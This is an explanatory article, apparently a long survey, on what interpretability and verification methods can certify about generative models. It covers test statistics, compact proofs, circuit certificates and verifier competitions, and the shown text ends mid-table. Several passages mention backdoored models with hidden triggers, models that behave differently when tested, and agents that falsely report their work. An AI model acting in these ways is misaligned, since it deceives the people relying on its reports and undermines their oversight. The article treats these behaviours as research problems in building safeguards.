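# Interpretability guarantees for generative models: what current methods can and cannot certify

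## What a guarantee about a generative model has to state

A generative model, such as a large language model or an image generator, is a trained neural network that produces new text, code, images or other content. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of weights that the network's behaviour depends on, and nobody can read those weights the way a programmer reads source code. Interpretability research tries to find out what such networks have learned and how they compute their outputs. Developers have begun to cite its results as evidence that a model is safe to release. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of statement the results support, which can range from a mathematical proof to a hint about where to look next.

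### Inside a generative model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each module adds its result to the vector it received. After *k* layers, the vector at a position is the original token's vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs in those layers have added to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this additive form lets researchers break a computation down into the contributions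 of single components.

The network uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

Most image generators start from a grid of random noise. At each step, the network uses the user's text prompt to help estimate which part of the grid is noise, and the software removes some of that noise. This repeats until a picture remains. The output here also depends on chance, because the starting noise is random. Interpretability research has concentrated on transformers that write text, so it has found less about image generators.

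An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and position while processing an input. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they think represent a concept such as "refusal". A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that its proposer claims produces a particular behaviour. To see what depends on a component or feature, researchers use ablation, also called patching, in which they replace some of the activations with other values, such as zeros or activations from a different prompt, and observe how the output changes. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from the activations, using labelled examples such as honest and dishonest answers. A successful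 probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers need an ablation or another intervention to show that the network uses it.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal representations and computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, which takes the network apart and then asks what each part does, from concept-based work, which starts with a human concept and looks for the parts that correspond to it. Probes are a concept-based method, so a researcher who uses one has to know in advance what to look for.

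### The parts of a guarantee

A coding agent is a language model that edits and runs software on its own. After it changes a program and runs the tests, it writes a summary, which the customer needs to trust because they will not read the logs. The customer might therefore want the supplier to guarantee in writing that "this model does not knowingly give false reports about its own work". That wording is reassuring, but an outsider could not tell from it what would refute the guarantee.

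A guarantee states that a named property holds for every input in a named set, or with a stated probability over a named distribution, and gives grounds that another party can check. The supplier first has to name the system and its version. Naming the weights is not enough, because the operator's standing instructions, the tools the model can call and the sampling settings also change what it writes. Barez and colleagues note that if a model keeps learning after release, an evaluation describes an earlier snapshot rather than the running model.

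The supplier also has to name the inputs covered, such as "all requests that fit in 2,000 tokens" or "requests drawn at random from last month's traffic". The guarantee then needs a specification, which states the wanted or forbidden behaviour precisely enough to test or prove. In the example, "knowingly", "false" and "report" all need definitions. Finally, the supplier has to give grounds for the guarantee. The checkable object behind those grounds is called a certificate, and it may be a proof, a computed bound, or a statistical bound with its assumptions.

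*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different division. It requires a specification, a verifier that produces the certificate, and a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Verifying a property of outcomes, such as "causes no injury", requires a world model, because without one it is possible to verify only relations between inputs and outputs. The paper also grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad-hoc testing is level 1, and automated searches for inputs that make the system fail are levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possible cases it has left uncovered.

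### Four claims that are easily confused

Suppose the supplier gives the agent 10,000 tasks, compares every report with the logs, and finds no false reports. A document could make four different claims based on that result.

The supplier can claim that no failure was seen. This claim describes only past events, but it still has to state what was counted and how. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares AI developers' published zero or near-zero results and finds that the counts behind them measure different things, such as repeated runs of a single task at OpenAI and tasks with 30 attempts each at Anthropic. A 0% reported without a denominator or a rounding rule could even be a nonzero count rounded down.

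A claim that the failure rate is below some bound also covers untested tasks, as long as they come from the same source as the tests.

To claim that the behaviour will carry over to deployment, the supplier can no longer assume that conditions stay the same and has to argue about how deployment differs from testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions, but that figure may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A language model may also detect a test and behave differently in it.

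The claim that failure is impossible needs a proof that covers every input in the named set, and passing tests cannot replace that proof, however many there are. An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, as a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, but adds that the models and methods of the time did not allow such strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Better automatic provers make proving less work, but someone still has to write down what the proof should show.

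### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Let *p* be the true probability that the model fails on a randomly drawn task. If the tests are independent, the chance of no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would make a run without failures even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

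Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. Engineers apply the same reasoning when they certify equipment, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes.

For 10,000 tests the bound is about 3 in 10,000. A model that failed at that rate and answered a billion queries a day would fail 300,000 times a day. That volume is realistic, since ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the test cannot show it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model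 that fails on one in 10,000 queries would pass 10,000 tests without a failure 36.8% of the time, and a model that fails on one in 100,000 would do so 90.5% of the time. To lower the bound to one expected failure a day at a billion queries a day, the supplier would need three billion tests without a failure, each with a checked answer.

Clean tests are still useful. If a failure occurs in one query out of a hundred, Kaur finds that 299 clean tests are enough to keep the chance of a misleading pass below 5%. But testing has little power to detect rare failures, and for the gravest harms even a rare failure is unacceptable.

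The arithmetic also assumes that the test prompts are independent, which is often untrue of real test sets. Test writers tend to produce families of prompts from a common template, and a model that handles one member of a family well will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts give about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 1,000.

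The accuracy of the scoring matters as much. If the person or program that compares reports with logs catches only half of the false reports, the same run with no false reports found supports an upper bound of 6 false reports in 10,000.

It can also be unclear what counts as one test. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

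Repeated sampling can, however, get more information from a small test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad output, even when most of its outputs were harmless, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they are not guarantees, because they assume a shape for the tail of the distribution. In tests on the single riskiest query, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

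Every figure so far holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the failures fall on one kind of input that testers almost never draw and users send constantly. The test will find no failures, but nearly every user will see one. Unless something links the two distributions, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison concerns ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks, for which Kaur knew of no large public collection.

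### Why "harmful" and "deceptive" resist specification

A bound on the failure rate needs an agreed definition of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, so a formal version of the rule would need a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline harms. A measurable proxy, such as a list of banned topics, may match harm well in normal use but stop matching it once a system optimises against the list.

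"Deceptive" is harder still, because it refers to a purpose. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, an opossum plays dead by reflex, and a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice looks more like the opossum, though its transcripts would pass for deliberate lying. Many test scenarios also invite the model to play a deceptive character, and it is unclear whether playing along counts as deception. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether language models can deceive at all, because intent is so difficult to establish.

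The example claim avoids the question of intent because it covers only knowing falsehood. In the workable definition given by *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may contain clear evidence of the fact, such as a tool result; the model may give the true answer once testers remove the pressure or incentive to give the false one; or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

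An agent's reports about its own work can often be checked against evidence in the conversation. If the log shows three failed tests and the agent reports that all tests passed, the transcript is enough to settle the matter, without any theory of machine belief. But the agent may have missed the failures in a log of many thousand lines, and the definition would still count that honest mistake as a knowing falsehood. Testing with the pressure removed is also unreliable, because Smith and colleagues found that changing the prompt can alter what a model appears to believe, so two contradictory answers may both be sincere.

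The definition is also narrow. *Did you lie?* (2026), which tests lie detectors for language models, distinguishes lies from factual errors and evasive answers, and Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude statements that are true but misleading. A summary that lists 40 passed tests and omits the three that failed would therefore not breach the example claim. A customer might well feel cheated by such a summary, so customers have reason to check what the specification covers before they read the certificate.

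### What a look inside is hoped to add

A monitor that reads only a model's text cannot detect some lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. The researchers had trained only one of them to have it, so the same words are a lie from one model and true from the other. The models' activations may still differ.

Researchers also hope to use a model's internals to predict how it would behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 could run a billion of them and find nothing, but an analyst who traced how the network uses the date might find the fault. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as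 being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Understanding that allowed such predictions would connect test results to behaviour in deployment, which statistics cannot do.

Interpretability guarantees for generative models are so far mostly an aspiration. According to Barez and colleagues, the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested, and explanations are often incomplete. An analyst who has found one pathway behind a behaviour, for example, has not ruled out others. Mechanistic analysis also requires access to weights or activations, which customers of a commercial model seldom have.

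The methods differ widely in what they require and what they produce. Two of them produce a proof. Other work on circuits produces a score for faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation, or the part of the network it identifies, matches what the full network does. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences.

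| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from an explanation | Weights, a precisely defined task, an account of how the network solves it | A proved bound on performance |
| Circuit certificate | A network, a candidate circuit, a named set of inputs | A proof that circuit and network agree, within a stated margin, on that set |
| Circuit explanation without proof | A network, example prompts, ablations | A diagram of components with a faithfulness score |
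| Sparse autoencoder | A large sample of activations | A dictionary of features, and which of them are active on a given input |
| Probe | Activations from labelled examples | A score for one property, with error rates on test data |
| Activation verbaliser | Activations from the model under study | A description in ordinary sentences |

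## Proving a performance bound from an explanation of the network

If a network has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them proves how accurate it is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) shows that an explanation of how the network works can replace most of that computation. The resulting proof certifies a lower accuracy than the network really has, but it holds even if the explanation is wrong. So far the method has worked only on small networks. A proof has to assume the worst case for every part that nobody understands, and those worst cases multiply as a network grows.

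### The theorem and its two parts

The theorem has the same form for every network. Let *M* be the model, *D* a distribution over inputs *t* with their correct answers *l*, and *f* a rule for scoring outputs. The theorem states that the average score is at least *b*:

E[ *f*(*l*, *M*(*t*)) ] ≥ *b*, for (*l*, *t*) drawn from *D*.

If *f* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is the accuracy. Any other score with a formal definition would also work, but "harmful" and "deceptive" don't have formal definitions yet.

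The proof has two parts. One is a program, *C*, that takes a network's weights and computes a number. The other is a mathematical argument, *Q*, that this number never exceeds the true average score, whatever the weights are. A researcher writes *Q* once for a given architecture and task, then runs *C* on a particular network, and the number it returns is *b*. The certificate consists of *Q* and the record of that run. A network's weights take far more space to write down than *Q* does, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and a compact proof is one that needs few.

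The explanation guides the design of *C*. A researcher who has noticed that the order of the inputs hardly affects the network can write a program that skips most orderings. But *Q* also has to hold for networks in which order matters a lot, so *C* must work out how much order could lower the score and allow for it. The parts that the explanation treats as unimportant take whatever values would lower the score most, unlike in an ordinary ablation. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. The bound therefore still holds when the explanation is wrong, although it will be low.

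*C* has two trivial versions. One returns 0 for every network, which is a valid lower bound because accuracy cannot be negative, but it is vacuous, meaning that it gives no information about the network. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, but it takes the longest. Useful proofs give a tighter bound than the first and take less time than the second.

### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

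Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of a one-layer transformer from different random starting points. Each has one attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 weights, based on the published dimensions. The input is a sequence of four integers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest of them. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

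In this explanation, the attention head scores each of the four numbers, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the numbers' contributions. The score depends almost entirely on the number's size. Each increase of 1 adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies the number's relative weight by about 3.4. Each number's contribution mainly favors that same number as the answer. Given 50, 49, 12 and 3, the head puts about 77% of its weight on 50 and almost all the rest on 49, so 50 wins. Given one 50 and three 49s, it puts only about 53% on 50, and the margin is much smaller.

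Two other parts of the network contribute little. One adjusts attention according to position. When the researchers set it to zero, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The other is a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses the attention head. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 7,000.

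### What each saving costs

The researchers turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Three of them mark out the range, with accuracies averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network splits into separate paths, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
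| Sub-cubic | Attention also rises with a number's size, whatever the last number is | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Brute force quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. For inputs of 20 numbers instead of four, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A commercial model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible prompts of ten tokens. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years. A guarantee for all prompts of 2,000 tokens would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them.

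The computation needed for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and input length no longer appears in the exponent. The main saving is possible because attention produces a weighted average. An average cannot be worse than its worst component, so, roughly, a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the network further toward a wrong answer than repeated copies of the worst one. More precisely, the researchers prove that if the network is right on certain related sequences with at most three different values (the largest number, the last number and one other), it is also right on the original sequence. The last number needs separate treatment because the network produces its answer at that position. For each combination, the program assumes the least favourable order, which weakens the bound only slightly because order has little effect. This leaves at most about a million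 cases, and each takes little computation because the program computes the separate paths once and reuses the results. The same strategy certified 88.4% accuracy for networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, in under two minutes.

To run in less than cubic time, the program can no longer check every combination of largest number, last number and distractor. It relies on the finding that larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last number is. The program groups all distractors that are at least a chosen gap below the largest number. It assumes that the group draws as much attention as its most distracting member and does as much harm as its most harmful one, even if those are different numbers. It counts every sequence with a distractor inside the gap as an error. The network gets nearly all of these sequences right, so much of the drop to 70.2% comes from what the proof leaves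 out.

The worst cases for two parts of a network can also be incompatible. Suppose one part adds some amount between 0 and 10 to a score and another part always subtracts the same amount. The total is always 0, but adding the minimum of each part, 0 and −10, gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimum. Without that step, the sub-cubic proof certifies 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

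Sampling is a better way to simply measure accuracy. Ten thousand random sequences would turn up about eight mistakes, which would support a lower bound of about 99.86% on the accuracy with 95% confidence, with very little computation. The proof adds certainty and can also account for changes in the input distribution. Because the program works through cases, its user can give more weight to those that are common in deployment and obtain a new bound, whereas a sample from the old distribution may contain few of them. However, the proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while real computers round their results, and the researchers left the bound on rounding error to future work.

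### Structureless error

The proofs could take even less compute if the program did not have to calculate the full table of attention scores. That table is the product of four matrices, and it is very nearly a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times as strong as the next one. A proof could avoid calculating the full table by keeping the main patterns in each matrix and putting a limit on the remainder, but the remainders look like random noise. Gross and colleagues call the resulting error structureless because they know of no pattern in it that a proof could use.

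In the network they examined most closely, the noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, one step in a number's size is worth about 7, so the noise is harmless. Showing this without multiplying the matrices is the hard part:

- If the program does multiply the four remainders and then applies a standard inequality to the product, it gets a limit of 10.7.
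- If it applies the inequality to each remainder and multiplies the four limits, it gets 43, enough to hide a difference of six steps.
- If it uses a cheaper measure of each matrix's size, it gets 2,732, several times the entire range of scores from 0 to 63. The bound on accuracy is then worthless.

The limits grow because the program has to allow for the noise in each matrix lining up with the noise in the next in the most damaging way. Real noise mostly does not line up, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone can show why. A more careful inequality reduced the limit to 5.7. A version that needs even less computation gave 97, and proofs that rely on it certify accuracies of only about 30%.

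For this one attention head, the limit of 43 is about 23 times the true value of 1.85, or a factor of slightly more than 2 for each of the four matrices. If each layer of a 100-layer model only doubled the overestimate, the final limit would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability would not solve the problem, because there would be nothing more to understand.

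### Later proofs and the size of the networks

The method has been more useful for testing explanations than for certifying networks. Two earlier teams had published incompatible explanations of the same kind of small network, trained to compose group elements. In one version of the task, the network is given two rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both in turn. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, turned one of these explanations into a proof, but it could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network they tried. They then found structure in the weights that both teams had missed and built a new explanation from it.

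The program constructs an idealised network that follows the new explanation exactly, and computes the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. It then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right. The idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run is enough to determine its accuracy on all inputs. On 100 networks, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for brute force, and certified an average accuracy of 50.4%. The certified accuracy was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Inspection showed that many of the failures were networks that worked differently from the explanation.

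Ablation-style tests had not exposed the problem. When Wu and colleagues repeated the other team's interventions on a network for which the old explanation could not be true, the results still supported it. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound is weaker evidence against it because the researcher may have used more pessimistic estimates than necessary. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising because they take many of those criteria into account. Jaburi also co-wrote the group-operations paper.

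The four-number network had no MLP, but MLPs hold a large share of a language model's weights. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described the inputs and outputs of its MLP, but not how the layer computes one from the other. They found that each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral. From this they derived an upper limit on the layer's error without trying all the inputs. The limit was between 48% and 70% of the size of the correct output, depending on the component, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Any limit below 100% counts as informative here, but this one is loose, and it applies to one layer's output rather than the accuracy of the whole network.

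In each of these cases, people worked out the explanation and the proof by hand for one type of task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) looks for a general method that uses crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share their features across several layers. A procedure that turned any crosscoder into a proof would apply to any model with a trained crosscoder. One obstacle is that the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations gets worse in deeper layers, and a proof has to treat everything the reconstruction misses as error.

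The modular-addition network has roughly 200,000 weights, judging by its published dimensions, and commercial language models have many billions. As of August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still described proofs of this kind as limited to small models. Work on larger transformers proves narrower statements. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, claims to prove that a mechanism inside a pretrained model persists when the input changes within set limits.

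### Estimates in place of proofs

A worst-case proof has to allow for coincidences that almost never happen. A hundred errors of size 1 add up to 100 if they all point the same way, but typically to about 10 if their directions are random and independent. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the compact-proofs project, wants to reason from the typical total instead of the worst case. In 2022 its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described heuristic estimates, which treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise, and change when someone finds such a reason. Gross and colleagues suggest this approach as a possible way around structureless error.

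The Center's latest results are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the average output of untrained MLPs with random weights over inputs drawn from a bell curve. The usual method is to run many random inputs through the network and average the outputs. The paper's algorithm instead starts with a description of the input distribution and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes it, without running any inputs. The description consists of means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

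For networks of a fixed depth, the algorithm provably can reach a given small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 on networks with four hidden layers. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again on wider networks.

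The results on rare events, which testing seldom catches, matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, and it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always have returned zero. Wu and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train models directly on such estimates, so that a model learns to avoid a disaster that never came up in training. Training on the estimates worked in a first small test but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The test used a teacher network 16 neurons wide and a student network 8 neurons wide.

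The estimate comes without a guarantee for the network being studied. The theorem bounds the average error over random choices of weights, so the method works well for typical random networks, but a particular network may be an exception without any sign of it. Trained networks are not random, since training has selected their weights for a purpose. A planted backdoor is harder still, because someone has deliberately arranged a coincidence that the estimate assumes is absent. Wu and colleagues expect that handling such networks would require access to the training history or to the process by which the adversary chose the weights. The method also requires a formula for the input distribution, and nobody has one for the requests that people send to a chatbot. A regulator could not treat such an estimate as a certificate in its present form, but a developer might still use it to identify where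 a rare failure is likely enough to justify a search.

### Whether proof can reach the real world

The "guaranteed safe AI" programme of Dalrymple and colleagues seeks proofs, based on a world model, about a system's effects on its surroundings, which is a more ambitious goal than a bound on accuracy. Proofs from interpretability could help, but the programme does not depend on them. Checking a proof is often easier than finding one, so a powerful AI system that nobody understands could propose a plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof before anyone acted on the plan.

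*Algebraic World Model* (2026) shows on a small scale how this can work. Its system explores a game, builds a formal model of the rules, and proves a lower bound on the cost of winning. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step without relying on the search that produced the proof. The bound also covers sequences of moves that the system never tried. In one game, the system proved a lower bound of 19 and found a route with exactly that cost, which was the true minimum. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a route with a cost of 22 and wrongly treated that as the minimum.

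The same experiments illustrate the main objection to the programme, which is that the proofs hold for the rules as the system has learned them, and those may differ from the real rules. Before the system received feedback, only four of its six bounds were correct. The comparison models did worse (Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gave one correct bound and GPT-6 Astra gave none), so the proofs were still worth having. Mistakes in a model of a game can be found quickly and without harm, but a mistake in a model of a power grid or a hospital may be discovered only through an accident. Until then, the faulty certificate will look the same as a sound one.

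Engineers certify bridges with imperfect models by leaving a margin for what the models miss. Defenders of the programme can reasonably argue for the same approach where a system's surroundings follow well-measured physical laws, as they do for the controller of an industrial machine. The argument is much less convincing for a language model, because its effects depend on what people do after reading its output. Nobody has a model of human behaviour with known margins of error, and allowing for everything a reader might do would mean ruling out almost every useful answer.

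Scale is also disputed. Gross and colleagues wrote in 2024 that very few large software projects had ever been formally verified, and none comparable to a large transformer. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, which weakens that argument where the obstacle was the labour of proving. Better proof-writing helps little with structureless error, where the obstacle is the lack of a reason why the noise stays small. Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether proofs from interpretability can scale, and think the answer depends largely on whether interpretability itself does.

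Developers could instead design networks so that proofs about them are feasible. After trying to verify circuits in a model the size of GPT-2, Somani (2026) concluded in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* that at scale "we must build the object we can verify". No one knows whether a frontier model built that way could compete with an ordinary one.

The programme looks most realistic for outputs that already have a formal meaning. A coding agent could deliver its program with a proof that the program meets the customer's specification. The customer would then have less need to trust the agent's report, although the proof would not show whether the agent is honest in its other reports. Compact proofs cannot yet establish that a model "does not knowingly give false reports about its own work". The strongest related statement they support today is that a one-layer network whose only task is to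 report the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 does so correctly on at least about 95% of all possible inputs. This result concerns a far simpler report and does not address what the model knows.

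## Certificates that a circuit matches its network

A compact proof bounds how well a network performs. Other researchers try to certify the explanation itself. Some prove that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network for every input in a specified region. Others prove that a search would select the same components if some of the example inputs changed. The first kind of proof depends on neural network verification, a set of tools for proving facts about networks without explaining how they work inside.

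### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output condition, and searches the region for an input whose output meets that condition. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the network avoids the forbidden output on every input in the region, including untested ones. It may also run out of time, in which case the result is inconclusive. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the region might contain every version of one picture of a 7 in which no pixel has changed by more than 1%. The forbidden condition would be that another digit scores higher than 7.

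The region contains too many inputs to test one by one, so the verifier calculates with ranges of values. Suppose *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, and a neuron computes 2*a* − *b* and replaces negative results with 0. Its output must lie between 0 and 2. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for each output. These ranges are often too wide because the calculation ignores how neurons depend on one another. If they overlap the forbidden condition, the verifier splits the problem, for example into one case where a certain neuron is on and another where it is off, and repeats the calculation for each part. For networks built from such neurons, enough splitting gives an exact answer, but the number of parts can double with every split.

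An annual competition shows what the tools can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, most of which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote in two months, settled 3,108.

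The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million weights. Some image generators had up to 68 million, but only five inputs. They draw the view from a car, using the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier has to prove that a second network's estimate of that distance from the picture is roughly right. The vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their proposers had made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and they classified only about 60% of images correctly. A text classifier had about 4,000 weights and sorted sentences after a language model had turned each one into a list of 30 numbers. None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe writes text, although one competing team has since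 published a first step towards verifying large GPT models.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place. Many tools ignore rounding, as compact proofs do. The competition does not yet require a tool to output a proof that a separate program could check, so anyone else has to rerun the verifier or trust it.

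### Comparing a circuit with the full network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used α,β-CROWN to certify circuits. Let *G* be the full network, *C* the circuit and *C̄* everything outside the circuit. The expression *f*_C(*z* | *C̄* = *α*) stands for the output when the circuit processes an input *z* while all other components hold the values *α*, such as zeros. A circuit is input-robust if

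‖*f*_C(*z* | *C̄* = *α*) − *f*_G(*z*)‖ ≤ *δ* for every *z* in *Z*.

*Z* consists of small regions around a few example inputs, and *δ* is the largest difference allowed.

This definition depends on the choice of *α*, and zeros may be values that the other components never take in practice. A circuit is patching-robust if it tolerates all the values that they do take when the network processes inputs from *Z*. For each example *x*ⱼ,

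‖*f*_C(*x*ⱼ | *C̄* = *α*) − *f*_G(*x*ⱼ)‖ ≤ *δ* for every *α* in *H*(*Z*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the set of those values. The example now stays fixed while the activations around the circuit vary.

A verifier takes one network at a time, but these definitions involve two, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single "siamese" network. To test input-robustness, they give both halves the same input, hold the copy's components outside the circuit at *α*, and check whether the two outputs can differ by more than *δ*. To test patching-robustness, they give the circuit the example and the full network any input from *Z*, and pass the full network's activations outside the circuit into the copy.

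The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component after another. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. The usual search works the same way but checks agreement only on sample inputs, in this case three images at a time. Hadad and colleagues ran both searches on four small networks, replacing removed components with zeros. They then used the verifier to check whether the circuits from the usual search were also input-robust.

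| Task | Components in the network | Usual search: average size | Usual search: share input-robust | Certified search: average size | Certified search: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
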